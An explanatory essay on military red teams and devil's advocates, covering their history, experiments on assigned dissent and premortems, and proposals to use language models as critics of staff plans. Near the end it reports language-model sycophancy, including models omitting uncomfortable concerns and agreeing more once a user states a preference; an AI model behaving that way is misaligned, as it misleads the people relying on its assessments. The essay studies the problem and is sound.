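# Language models as devil's advocates and red-team critics of military staff plans

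## Red teams and devil's advocates in military planning

In military planning, a red team is a group that challenges its own side's plans and reasoning. A devil's advocate is one person assigned by a superior to argue against the favoured position, whatever that person believes. Armed forces have used both for decades, and some people now propose giving part of the work to a language model. The model would criticise the plan the staff had written, and the staff would decide what, if anything, to change.

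A language model is a computer program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and answer questions, turning it into a product such as ChatGPT or Claude.

A program that criticises plans could just as easily recommend one. Under recommender framing, officers ask it for the option it rates best, while under critic framing they ask only for objections to their own option and questions about it. People who favour the critic role expect officers to keep thinking when the program's output is a problem to solve, and worry that they will stop if it is an answer. Researchers can test this claim about human behaviour. The critic role is much older than the software, and headquarters have often struggled to make use of the people who filled it.

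### How a staff builds a plan

A staff plan is a plan that staff officers prepare for their commander to approve. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) divides the work into seven steps. First, a higher authority orders planning to begin. In mission analysis, the staff then establishes what the higher commander wants, which other actors matter, what limits apply and what might go wrong. Next, the staff develops several courses of action, meaning alternative ways of carrying out the mission. It analyses these, partly by wargaming, then compares them and recommends one. The commander decides, and the staff writes the detailed operation plan.

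The staff makes planning assumptions during mission analysis. For example, if nobody yet knows how a neighbouring government will react to NATO's arrival and planning cannot wait, the staff writes down a claim about the reaction and treats it as true. Under the NATO doctrine, an assumption is valid if it is logical, realistic and necessary for planning to continue. Planners may not assume away a critical problem, for instance by crediting their own forces with unrealistic successes. They also check each assumption against the list of known risks. If an assumption turns out to be false, the staff has to plan a "branch", an alternative way for the operation to continue.

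There is a formal check on assumptions, but the officers who need an assumption also judge whether it is realistic. Some assumptions come from a superior headquarters with the strategic guidance, so an officer who doubts one is doubting that headquarters. Others are never listed. In an essay on The Forge (2023), an Australian Department of Defence website, a student at the Australian Command and Staff College distinguished explicit assumptions from implicit ones, which are obscured by words like "generally" and "typically". The student counted 62 references to assumptions in Australia's joint planning procedure. These dealt much more with identifying and listing assumptions than with testing whether they hold.

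The later steps build on the assumptions accepted during mission analysis. Each course of action has to be feasible, worth its likely losses and expense, complete, clearly different from the others and able to accomplish the mission. These tests are sensible, but planners apply them as if the assumptions were true. If the staff has assumed that a port will be open, a course of action that depends on the port passes as feasible.

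Wargaming has a similar limit. Officers play each course of action against what they judge to be the adversary's most likely and most dangerous moves, and see where it fails. NATO recommends this "whenever time permits" and cautions that the results are data points about risk and opportunity, and neither validate nor invalidate a course of action. The players usually start from the same assumptions as the planners, often because the same people do both jobs.

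By the time of the decision briefing, the commander has validated the mission analysis, set the criteria for choosing between courses of action and perhaps described in broad terms which ones to develop. The staff briefs the assumptions again at this point, but reopening one means undoing work the commander has already approved. It also takes time from subordinate units. When headquarters plan one after another, NATO's rule of thumb is that each should use no more than a third of the available time before its commander decides, leaving the rest for the units below it.

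These conditions encourage groupthink, a group's drift into agreement that suppresses doubts and alternatives. The psychologist Irving Janis made the term well known in the early 1970s with studies of American foreign-policy failures such as the Bay of Pigs landing. Groupthink can develop without an order, as when one officer keeps quiet out of loyalty and another takes the silence for agreement and decides that a private doubt must be mistaken. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) concentrates on two of the social pressures listed by the psychologist Robert Cialdini: people give extra weight to those who hold power, and they look to others for guidance when unsure. Both pressures are strong in a headquarters late at night, when a general is waiting for a briefing.

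### Three things called a red team

"Red team" first meant the people who play the enemy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colours to *Kriegsspiel*, the Prussian army's tabletop wargame of the early nineteenth century. Blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for their opponents. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government with the Soviet Union as red. *פרקליט השטן* ("Devil's Advocate"), an article in the Israeli army's journal *Maarachot*, traces the name to this Soviet connection. The British handbook calls a group that plays the enemy a red cell and warns that people often confuse it with a red team.

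A red team in the British sense, the one that matters for staff plans, subjects its own organisation's plans, programmes, ideas and assumptions to "rigorous analysis and challenge". It is easy to confuse with a red cell, whose officers play the enemy, because a red team may also consider the plan from the enemy's point of view. The definition in the U.S. Army's *Red Team Education and Training* (2014) explicitly includes the adversary's perspective. But if a plan assumes that an ally will open its airspace, a red cell may never test that assumption, because the enemy does not control the ally's decision. A red team would ask at the outset what the staff will do if the ally refuses.

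In computing, red teams attack systems to find their weaknesses. According to Majumdar and colleagues, the US National Security Agency pioneered this in the 1980s to assess the security of classified systems, and AI developers later adopted the term for exercises in which people try to draw incorrect or harmful behaviour out of a model. Majumdar and colleagues complain that AI red teaming has narrowed to finding flaws in finished models, whereas the original exercise questioned whether a project made sense from its conception. The language model is the target in AI red teaming, but would be the critic under the proposal for military staffs.

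### How armies made dissent official

The devil's advocate was originally a church official who argued against candidates for sainthood. Pope Sixtus V created the office in the late sixteenth century, according to Marchio (2023) in *Analytical Tradecraft*. The best-known military version came out of the war of October 1973, when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel after Israeli analysts had concluded that the two countries' troop movements posed no threat.

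A state inquiry, the Agranat Commission, followed. Brookings' *The Fog of Certainty* reports that, as a result, the chief of staff had to resign, the prime minister and defence minister later left office, and the foreign ministry and the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, did more of their own analysis. Israeli intelligence also set up a unit to argue against prevailing assessments, called *Ipcha Mistabra*, an Aramaic phrase meaning roughly "the opposite is more likely". The popular version, in which a "tenth man" must disagree whenever nine colleagues agree, comes largely from the film *World War Z*, and Majumdar and colleagues call it somewhat fictionalised.

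American intelligence agencies also tried a devil's advocacy programme after the 1973 war, and Marchio describes the programme as largely unknown. The Hamas attack of October 2023 prompted Marchio to write about it. That attack surprised Israel again, fifty years after the war, even though Israel had set up an office to contradict its analysts.

Around 2000, American forces were using red teams mainly as opponents. The Joint Advanced Warfighting Program used one in a 1999–2000 experiment to test new ideas for attacking mobile missiles against an enemy that adapted (JAWP, 2001). The most famous case is Millennium Challenge 2002, a very large exercise run by US Joint Forces Command. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the force playing a Gulf adversary and sank much of the American fleet early on with missiles and small boats. The red force had found a serious weakness in the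 plan, but the organisers had other things scheduled to test, so they refloated the ships and restricted what the red force could do next. Van Riper gave up the command in protest.

*Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?* (Gerber, 2026) lists errors that commanders later saw in their planning for the 2003 Iraq war. They had overestimated the capacity of Iraqi security forces, failed to see that purging Baath party members could feed an insurgency, and underestimated sectarian violence. These were errors about how people would behave, and adding detail to the invasion timetable would not have revealed them.

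In response, the Army set up a school at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, called the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies (UFMCS). The school traces its origin to the recommendations of a task force under the Army's chief of staff (UFMCS, 2019). Most accounts date its founding to 2004, though a 2014 Army page gives 2006. It taught critical thinking, cultural empathy, self-awareness and ways to counter groupthink. *What We Do and How*, a description of the courses, says planners needed this training because they assume that people on the other side of the world share their beliefs (mirror-imaging), and because they make many small decisions that are each "close enough" but together become "the seeds of failure".

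In Red Team Thinking's *U.S. Army Moves To Close Red Teaming University* (2020), Bryce Hoffman describes the Army's course for red-team leaders, which he took in 2015 as the first civilian from outside government. His classmates were eleven Army officers and an Air Force intelligence officer. Over three months they read dozens of books, from Clausewitz to Daniel Kahneman, and practised techniques such as the premortem, in which planners suppose that the plan has failed and explain why. Their instructor was a retired colonel who had helped plan the invasion of Iraq.

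Joint doctrine took longer. During its drafting, Armed Forces Journal's *Don't box in the red team* (2012) warned that independent red teams would end if the doctrine described red teams chiefly as a tool for emulating adversaries and understanding the operating environment. The resulting Joint Doctrine Note 1-16 (May 2016), which was not binding, avoided that emphasis. The Federation of American Scientists' *Red Teams Needed to Critique Military Operations* reproduces the note's main points, which are that red teams should help commanders and staffs to "challenge assumptions" and "mitigate groupthink", and that they should be separate from the main planners and the intelligence staff, with a different chain of approval for what they write.

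The UK Ministry of Defence, by contrast, moved away from formal red teams in its 2021 handbook. The handbook cited the Chilcot Inquiry, whose 2016 report found British preparation for the Iraq war "wholly inadequate", and suggested that red teaming might have led to a better outcome. But formal teams took time to assemble, the resources for them were often lacking, and events could move too fast for them. The Ministry now wanted ordinary staff to adopt a "red team mindset" and use quick critical techniques in their daily work, keeping formal teams for harder problems. This makes criticism much easier to get, but it gives up some of the independence that the American note insisted on, because officers are again checking their own assumptions.

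### The red team at Central Command

Gerber served in 2012 and 2013 on the red team of US Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East and Afghanistan. Gerber describes the job as "an internal audit of thought". Such red teams look for three kinds of failure: biases such as optimism and mirror-imaging; blind spots caused by organisational silos; and unevaluated assumptions, on which a whole plan may depend despite weak arguments or evidence for them. Gerber considers these assumptions the most dangerous.

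In 2013, the red team challenged two important assumptions in the command's plans for Afghanistan and Syria. The first was that Afghan security forces would protect the government and keep the Taliban from retaking control after the international mission ended. The second was that Syria's civil war would soon bring down President Bashar al-Assad. The red team argued that the Afghan forces might not be capable and that Assad might last longer than expected.

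Later events supported the red team's doubts. The Taliban entered Kabul in August 2021, and Assad stayed in power until December 2024. These examples still call for some caution, because a team that doubted everything would also have doubted these assumptions. A former member chose the two examples with hindsight, and Gerber does not say how many of the team's challenges proved wrong.

How the objections were handled is more instructive than whether they were right. By Gerber's account, the planners acknowledged the alternatives but had no clear process for writing a formal contingency plan without an explicit order. Nobody had an incentive to complicate an already complex effort or an obligation to show the alternatives to the decision-makers. The 2026 NATO doctrine leaves room for the same difficulty. It calls for branch planning when an assumption *becomes false*, but a critic raises an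 objection earlier, when the assumption is only doubtful and the staff is busy.

Gerber's remedy borrows from the intelligence agencies. Since its 2015 revision, Intelligence Community Directive 203 has required analysts to identify core assumptions, present credible alternatives and record why they rejected those alternatives. Gerber would similarly require that red-team findings go to the commander and that planners write down their reasons for rejecting any. A commander could still ignore the red team, but there would be a record of it.

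Gerber makes four proposals. All planners would learn to test assumptions, beginning with as little as a two-hour module in basic training. Commands would get the red-team capability that suits their work, which might mean a permanent team for European Command or Indo-Pacific Command and occasional outside reviews for Africa Command or Space Command. Planners would have to audit a plan's core assumptions every time they reviewed it. They would also recheck assumptions when forecasts changed, for example when a regime was expected to become less stable. Gerber, who works at RAND, names the RAND Forecasting Initiative as one possible tool. The forecasting proposal addresses a real weakness of one-off criticism, since an assumption that is reasonable at the time of a review may become untenable within months.

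### Why the teams disappeared

The Army's red-team school closed in 2021, as Gerber writes, but the decision came earlier. In October 2020 its director, Mark French, told Hoffman that the Army would withdraw the school's $2.5 million in funding from 1 October 2021 and spend it on other priorities. According to Red Team Thinking, the Marine Corps had shut its own red-team school at Quantico a couple of years before.

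Red-team positions also dwindled, and the 2012 warning came true through attrition rather than doctrine. Oren's *Maximize Your Returns* (2026) reports that a September 2024 query of the Army's personnel structure found 235 red-team positions across the active Army, the National Guard and the Reserve. Most red teams sat within intelligence sections, where the 2016 joint note had said they should not be. The Army's main planning manual mentions red teaming ten times in more than 400 pages. Garri Hendell's *Farewell US Army's Red Team, Long Live Red Teaming*, published in The Forge, reports that the Army formally removed designated red-team slots from its divisions in September 2025. Gerber notes that many commands kept red cells to emulate the adversary but dropped the standing teams that probed their own reasoning.

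Explanations for the closure differ. Hoffman, who sells red-team training, blames the Trump administration's lack of interest in contrary analysis and the cost of the border wall. Coffee or Die Magazine grouped the closure with other cuts in late 2020, when the Army and Marines were moving money from counterinsurgency to countering Russia and China. Steven Bucci, a retired special forces officer, told the magazine that the decision was shortsighted. Hendell also cites the routine of units in garrison, which spend their days on training tasks with well-defined end states that give a critic of assumptions very little to do.

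Gerber lists time, resources and resistance to being challenged as obstacles to red teaming, and the essay answers four objections that planners raise. One is delay. Gerber replies that a false assumption does far more harm in the field than in the briefing room. But every challenge takes time from a fixed number of planning days, including challenges to assumptions that turn out to be sound. Gerber gives no figures for the harm avoided or the time spent. Another objection is that constant challenge will spoil cooperation. Gerber answers that red teams test the logic of a plan and do not second-guess the people in charge, though an officer whose plan is being tested may see little difference.

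Gerber answers the other two objections more convincingly. Planners say that red teams identify problems and nothing changes. Gerber agrees, but blames the system for treating findings as optional briefings. Planners also say that they already wargame. Gerber correctly replies that a plan can do well in a wargame and still rest on a faulty assumption about a partner's forces or about logistics, because the game tests how the plan performs against an enemy without testing the assumptions behind it.

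In *On Red Team's Closure*, logos52, a blogger who trained at the school around 2010, calls the closure "100% justified", while describing red teaming as a core part of their professional identity. They argue that the principles were sound but the delivery was bloated. In their account, many of the tools needed structured facilitation and long stretches of attention, which suited a permanent think tank better than busy leaders. They also say that leaders who went through the training hesitated when something unexpected happened. The blogger would have kept about a fifth of the original structure and rebuilt the rest around speed and judgement.

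This is one person's experience, but people who disagree about the closure confirm part of it. Hoffman calls the school invaluable but concedes that its programme, which lasted twelve weeks for special forces officers, was more than some commands could absorb. The British had reached a similar view of formal teams by 2021. This evidence shows that the old model was hard to fit into the working week of a headquarters, but not that the Army was right to leave the school without a successor. $2.5 million a year is a small sum in a defence budget.

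### Why a language model looks attractive

logos52's post argues that producing alternative perspectives used to take weeks of workshops and scarce facilitators, but language models can now produce dozens of high-quality critiques in minutes. The hard part is now judging which objections matter and when to stop the analysis. The post offers no test of the critiques' quality, and someone still has to read through a list of forty objections. Still, it is hard to dispute that models make critiques faster and easier to produce. Oren wants trained red-team members in divisions, brigades and battalions, most of which have none. Oren does not suggest a model for the job, but a battalion staff with a laptop and permission to use a model could have some sort of critic at any hour, without waiting for the Army to create a position.

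A model also has no career to protect, whereas a major who tells a general that the plan rests on wishful thinking may need that general's good opinion at the next promotion board. The staff can have the model raise the awkward question so that no officer has to be first. This does not settle whether people take an objection seriously when they know its source was assigned to object, which psychologists have studied with human devil's advocates.

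Gerber's account makes the attraction look narrower, though. In 2013, Central Command had a red team on site, the team picked two assumptions that deserved the attention, and the planners agreed that the alternatives were possible. But the command had no rule for taking the challenge to someone with the authority to order a different plan. Making criticism easier to produce would not have supplied that rule, and more objections might have made each one easier to set aside.

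Gerber sees AI as a source of further trouble in planning generally, but does not consider its use as a critic. The essay warns that AI systems can encode biases from their training data, create blind spots because users cannot see how they reach their results, and produce confident output based on assumptions that nobody has validated. These problems apply to a model used as a critic as much as to one used as a planner. A model might criticize a plan for neglecting a threat that was common in its training texts but miss one that was rarely written about. The risk is greater if the staff used the same model to help draft the plan, since the model may fail to question an assumption that it introduced.

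## Experiments with human devil's advocates

Psychologists and management researchers tested assigned dissent for decades before anyone used a language model for it. They measured different outcomes, which are easy to confuse. A technique may lead people to list more objections to a plan, or to feel less confident in it, without improving their decision, because a staff can abandon a sound plan over many weak objections.

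### How well groupthink has held up

Armed forces often justify red teams as a remedy for groupthink, so it matters how sound the theory is. Janis based it on case histories, comparing American failures such as Pearl Harbor, the Bay of Pigs and the escalations in Korea and Vietnam with two successes, the Marshall Plan and the Cuban missile crisis. This method is flawed because Janis already knew how each case had ended. If a close-knit group ignores a warning and no harm follows, nobody holds an inquiry, and a psychologist is unlikely to learn of the case.

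Lumen Learning's textbook chapter *Group Decision Making* describes a split among scholars. Many see groupthink in well-known bad decisions by governments and businesses, while others, such as Kramer in 1998, doubt that it matters much in real groups. Kramer re-examined the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam using records that Janis had not had, and argued that the presidents' political calculations explained more than pressure inside the group did. Laboratory researchers have also struggled to confirm Janis's idea that cohesion is a main cause of groupthink, since groups whose members like each other do not reliably make worse decisions.

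The part of the theory about information has better support. Klocke (2007) cites an analysis of historical cases by Peterson and colleagues, in which top management teams that were more open to outside information made better decisions. Klocke also cites Tasa and Whyte, who had observers rate groups of business students in a company simulation. The groups that did more to identify their goals, generate alternatives, process information accurately and weigh risks performed better. These are correlations, and a capable team may simply be both more open and more successful. Still, a critic could be useful to a headquarters even if Janis was wrong about why groups stop looking for bad news.

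### Criticism compared with consensus

In the late 1960s, management researchers began comparing ways of arguing about strategy. In the "expert" approach, decision-makers receive a plan with a recommendation. Devil's advocacy adds a critique of that plan. Dialectical inquiry instead adds a complete rival plan based on opposing assumptions, and has people debate the two plans. In the consensus approach, the group talks until everyone can accept a decision.

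The best-known comparison of devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry and consensus is a laboratory study that Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan published in 1986. In the devil's advocacy groups, half the members drafted recommendations and the assumptions behind them, the other half attacked the draft, and they revised it until both halves could accept it. These groups and the dialectical inquiry groups produced better recommendations and assumptions than the consensus groups, and the dialectical inquiry groups produced slightly better assumptions than the devil's advocacy groups. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, more eager to keep working together and more willing to accept the group's decisions. That drawback of the other two methods matters for a military staff, whose members have to keep working together after the briefing.

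Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, looked for the reason by comparing groups with their own members. Groups using either conflict method produced significantly better recommendations and assumptions than their average member, but consensus groups did not.

Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis pooled the experiments on devil's advocacy. It found that individuals who faced a devil's advocate made better judgements than those who did not, according to De Dreu and Weingart's (2003) summary. *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects on face-to-face and computer-mediated group decision making* (Valacich and Schwenk) likewise reports that both conflict methods had improved group performance over expert approaches. This is the closest the older research comes to testing whether an adviser should criticise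 or recommend. But in the classic design, people who received a critique had also seen the recommendation. The result therefore supports adding a critique to a recommendation, but does not show how well people would do with only a critique of their own plan.

Researchers have not settled whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry is better. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, reviewed 52 studies and found that experiments favoured devil's advocacy, while case and field studies supported dialectical inquiry. Results from individual experiments are also mixed. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, gave 25 groups a complex planning task. The devil's advocacy groups produced better assumptions than the dialectical inquiry groups, the reverse of the 1986 result.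 They also took longer, which is surprising because writing a whole rival plan seems like more work. In *The Boundaries Extended* (1991), business students and experienced managers played a company game, and those using dialectical inquiry ended up in a better long-term position than those using devil's advocacy or consensus. Contrary to earlier experiments, participants also liked dialectical inquiry best.

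It is uncertain how far these findings apply to a military headquarters. Fjermestad notes that the experimental groups were mostly students, although Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, recruited fast-advancing middle managers. He also notes that leaders took part in the case and field studies but not in the experiments. That difference matters because a general's presence changes who speaks and when. Results also varied with whether participation was active or passive, and officers who read a list of objections from a computer participate more passively than the students who spent a session attacking each other's drafts.

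### Assigned and sincere dissent

The business experiments usually compared a devil's advocate with no organised opposition. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth instead compared the devil's advocate with someone who really disagreed. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes the first experiment, which Nemeth began in 1998 with three graduate students at Berkeley. Four people sat at a table, separated by partitions, and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering, choosing from eight bands, from "$1 to $75,000" up to "over $525,000". Everyone started below $150,000.

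The messages that each participant saw from the others were scripted. Two of the supposed colleagues agreed with the participant, and the third either agreed as well or argued for a high award. The dissenter's arguments were always the same, but some participants believed that the dissenter meant them, and others believed that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

Afterwards the participants wrote down their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter generally had the most thoughts of their own, rather than paraphrases of what they had read, and they considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate wrote more in defence of the position they already held. Nemeth interprets this as participants convincing themselves they had been right all along.

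The worry that role-played dissent backfires comes from this experiment, but the results support a narrower claim. Participants defended their own views more when they faced a devil's advocate than when they faced a sincere dissenter. This does not show that a devil's advocate is worse than no dissent. Participants were also deciding a compensation award, which has no correct answer, so nobody can say which of them judged the case better.

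One explanation was that people had discounted the devil's advocate because they did not know what that person really thought. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) tested this in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, in which groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds. An accomplice of the experimenters typed the dissenting comments from a script. Depending on the version, the group did not know the devil's advocate's own opinion, knew that the advocate privately agreed with the majority, or knew that the advocate believed the dissenting arguments. In the third version, the advocate differed from a sincere dissenter only in that the experimenter had assigned the role.

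Participants who had faced sincere dissent listed more solutions to the problem, and more creative ones, than those who had faced a devil's advocate. The three kinds of devil's advocate did not differ on any measure. Nemeth suggests that a person playing a part shows no courage, and that others engage less because they cannot hope to change the mind of someone who is acting. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth argues that the power of a majority lies in its unanimity, and that one challenger, even a mistaken one, can free other people to think.

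In *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues put 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations into groups of three and measured which information each group chose to look at. In some groups all three members had privately preferred the same option, while in others one member had disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind used a devil's advocate. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they favour (confirmation bias), and real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to prevent this. Confidence helped to explain the difference, presumably because people who are sure of an answer see little reason to look for evidence against it.

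Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001), summarising their experiments with groups of two to seven people, report that devil's advocacy reduced confirmation bias, but less than genuine dissent did. This is much more encouraging than Nemeth's results. The two sets of experiments differ in the task and in what the researchers counted, and Nemeth's participants never had a live conversation with the critic.

A devil's advocate may also work best when someone in the group already has doubts. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied the tendency to keep investing in a losing course of action. They asked participants privately how they would divide money between two alternatives, then formed groups of three whose members agreed or disagreed. Over several decisions, the tendency weakened in groups that both disagreed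 and had a devil's advocate. Perhaps the formal role helped members voice their disagreement. Pulling out is not always the wiser choice, and Greitemeyer and colleagues leave open whether continuing to invest is rational.

The best evidence on decisions with a clear right or wrong answer comes from studies of real disagreement. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) gave 135 groups of three a hiring case with four candidates. Each member held different facts, and the group could identify the best candidate only by pooling them. Groups that began by agreeing on a wrong candidate hardly ever found the right one, while groups that began divided found the right one more often, even when all three members had started with a wrong choice.

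The business and psychological experiments are compatible. Assigned criticism leads to higher-rated plans than no criticism, and sincere disagreement makes people think and search more widely than assigned criticism does. Commanders cannot order officers to disagree sincerely, so before appointing a devil's advocate they should probably find out whether anyone already disagrees, for example by collecting views in writing ahead of the meeting.

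### Premortems and other structured techniques

A premortem avoids some of the trouble with an appointed critic, because everyone supplies objections. The psychologist Gary Klein popularized the exercise in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007), which presents it as a way for people with reservations to speak up safely. The leader announces that the project has failed, everyone separately writes down why, and they then take turns reading out one reason each until the list is complete. Collins's *The premortem* retells one of Klein's examples, from a project to build algorithms for military air-campaign planners. A previously silent team member said the algorithms would not run efficiently on laptops in the field. The developers turned out to have a shortcut they had been reluctant to mention.

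The research behind the premortem is thin, as Collins says. Klein's magazine article on the method relies on a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington. People who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who imagined that it might happen. Klein's article describes this as a 30% improvement in the ability to "correctly identify" reasons, but Mitchell and colleagues did not assess whether the reasons were any good.

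Several later experiments measured confidence. Collins describes one by Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in which 178 university students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. A premortem lowered their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or only cons. After the students thought of solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) asked 53 students about a university's response to a possible security breach. Some imagined that the plan had failed, some that it had succeeded, and some did an unrelated task. Confidence dropped most after the premortem, with an effect size of 0.81 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call large. In a second experiment with 43 students, doing the exercise in a group rather than alone made no detectable difference.

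Whether lower confidence is an improvement depends on the plan. These students judged scenarios that nobody carried out, so the study had no results to check their confidence against. A premortem that lowered confidence in good and bad plans equally would have scored just as well.

Lower confidence does not necessarily lead people to act. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports three experiments and a pilot, run with Annie Duke and Maurice Schweitzer, with 2,345 participants in all. Participants predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Doing a premortem made them less confident, especially compared with imagining success. It also led them to blame the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, and they did no more to improve their results than participants who had not done one. These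 were individuals thinking about their own affairs, but a military staff could easily do the same, blaming an imagined defeat on fog and a treacherous ally without changing its own timetable.

*Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams, with 68 members in total, through the early part of a year-long project. On average, each team thought of 17.8 reasons the project might fail and 16.7 ways to deal with them. A common worry was that the game was too complex, but few teams simplified theirs. Central Command's planners responded similarly in 2013, when they accepted that the red team's alternatives were possible but continued as before.

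The most favourable experiment, published by Gallop and colleagues in 2016 and described by Collins, compared premortems with brainstorming. Working in teams of four to six, 101 experienced programme managers and engineers had 45 minutes to find the risks in adding a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously used only a contact fuse, and to recommend changes to the plan. Senior faculty members scored the results without knowing which technique each team had used. Premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and proposed better changes. They also identified more of the unforeseen problems from the historical case behind the scenario. The task was much closer to military planning than asking students for their opinions of a password policy, but the experiment used only one scenario, and brainstorming does not ask people to look for failure in the way a premortem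 does.

Organisations that use premortems tend to like them. EFCOG, an association of US Energy Department contractors, reviewed 39 premortems from almost eight years of projects at the Savannah River nuclear site and concluded that the premortems had made teams much better at identifying risks. This is weaker evidence than the torpedo experiment because the people assessing the technique had adopted it themselves.

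Another well-known structured technique used by intelligence agencies is the analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst draws up a table of possible explanations, marks each piece of evidence as consistent or inconsistent with each one, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*, compared analysts who had just learned this method with colleagues who used no particular method. The trained analysts' probability judgements were no more accurate. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly, then averaging them across analysts, improved accuracy a good deal.

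### A critic with no standing to lose

In Nemeth's second experiment, asking someone to play devil's advocate was enough to remove the benefit of their dissent. A language model told to attack a plan is always in that position. The staff knows it would have objected to any plan, including an excellent one, so they learn nothing from the fact that it objects. Its objection also takes no courage. If a colonel risks a career to say that the port will be closed, other officers have a reason to look at the port again before they hear the argument.

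The other reading starts from the difficulties a person faces in the role. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that people playing the part may argue unconvincingly because they do not believe their case, and may feel that their place in the group is under threat. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) adds that challenging powerful members can get a devil's advocate ostracised. A model has no place in the group to lose, so it can repeatedly make the strongest case it is capable of against a general's favourite option.

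Chiang and colleagues go further and suggest that a model could present "genuine opposing viewpoints". This is hard to accept, because a model that argues for whichever side it is assigned is playing a role, and its listeners know who assigned it.

The two readings are partly about different people, the listeners and the advocate. Nemeth's experiments kept the words the same for every kind of dissenter, so they isolated how listeners discount a critic who is acting on request. In a real headquarters, a human devil's advocate may also argue badly out of fear or boredom. Using a language model could plausibly remove that problem while listeners still discounted the criticism because it was requested.

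The experiment by Greitemeyer and colleagues tested only people, but it suggests another way a model might help. If an assigned critic is most useful to a group that already disagrees, the model's objection could make it easier for a major who doubts the plan to say so, and the major's dissent would be sincere. But a commander who sees a page of objections from the model might decide that the plan has been criticized enough and never ask the major. Since that experiment, researchers have put AI devil's advocates into groups, including groups with unequal power.

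## How a language model is set up to criticise a plan

People direct a language model with a prompt, the text they type in or attach. *How to Become the AI-Empowered Iron Major* (Champion, 2025) offers staff officers ready-made prompts, including one for generating three courses of action for the structure of a new Army command. To use the model as a critic instead, the officers would attach a structure they had designed themselves and ask what could make it fail.

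The idea of using a language model to test a superior's plan goes back at least to April 2023, when Jensen and Tadross, in *How Large-Language Models Can Revolutionize Military Planning*, imagined a major who keeps querying a model about a colonel's favourite offensive and annoys the colonel with the results. In practice, the model might raise too few objections, because models are prone to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) lists several forms of sycophancy, including omission, in which the model leaves out a relevant concern because raising it would be uncomfortable. Officers cannot tell from a favourable review what it has left out, so much of the work of setting up a critic goes into preventing such omissions.

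### An invented plan with five weaknesses

In an invented plan, a task force has 72 hours to evacuate 6,000 civilians from a coastal city before a civil war reaches it. Buses will collect them at a stadium inland and drive them to the city's only port, where two chartered ferries will take them to a neighbouring country. Each ferry carries 500 people and needs twelve hours for a round trip, including loading, so each can make six trips, and together they can carry exactly 6,000 people.

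| What the draft relies on | Why it may fail |
|---|---|
| The port stays open for 72 hours | The ferries need local pilots and tug crews, who may flee with their families |
| There are 6,000 people to move | The figure comes from an embassy register, and many people never registered |
| The buses reach the port on time | Every bus has to cross one bridge, which fleeing residents will also use |
| The neighbouring country admits passengers as they land | Its harbour has a small immigration office, and nobody has asked how fast it works |
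| A militia near the harbour holds its fire | The planners assume that it fears foreign condemnation as much as they would |

The staff has written down only the first of these as a planning assumption. The timetable has no spare sailing, so a problem with any of them would leave people behind.

### What the staff gives the model and what it keeps back

The model needs the mission, the constraints, the stated assumptions and the draft plan. If the staff doesn't mention that fighting has closed the airport, for example, the model will probably produce a useless objection about the airport. Without the ferry timetable, the model cannot detect that there is no spare sailing.

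Champion warns officers never to put classified material into commercial tools that the Defense Department has not accredited. He suggests starting with open sources and adding the classified data later on a closed network. The staff could discuss pilots and bridges with a critic on the open network, but would have to hold back its intelligence about the militia until it moved to the closed one.

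The staff should also avoid telling the model which option the commander prefers. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, tested 106 models on 20 personal decisions, from naming a cat to choosing a job. Both options were always defensible, so changes in the answers came from the wording. When the user claimed to have "settled on" an option before asking whether it was better, agreement rose by 24 percentage points on average, and rose in 105 of the 106 models. Sounding unsure does not prevent this, since nearly every model agreed more with a user who ended the sentence with "maybe?" than with one who ended it with "right?".

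Reviewing an evacuation plan is very different from giving a yes-or-no answer about a cat's name, but withholding the preferred option from the model takes little effort. The UK Ministry of Defence already advises team leaders to avoid stating a preferred option early on, for the benefit of the human members of the team. The model still needs to know the commander's intent, meaning the result the commander wants. A staff that is still comparing several courses of action can paste them in without marking the favourite.

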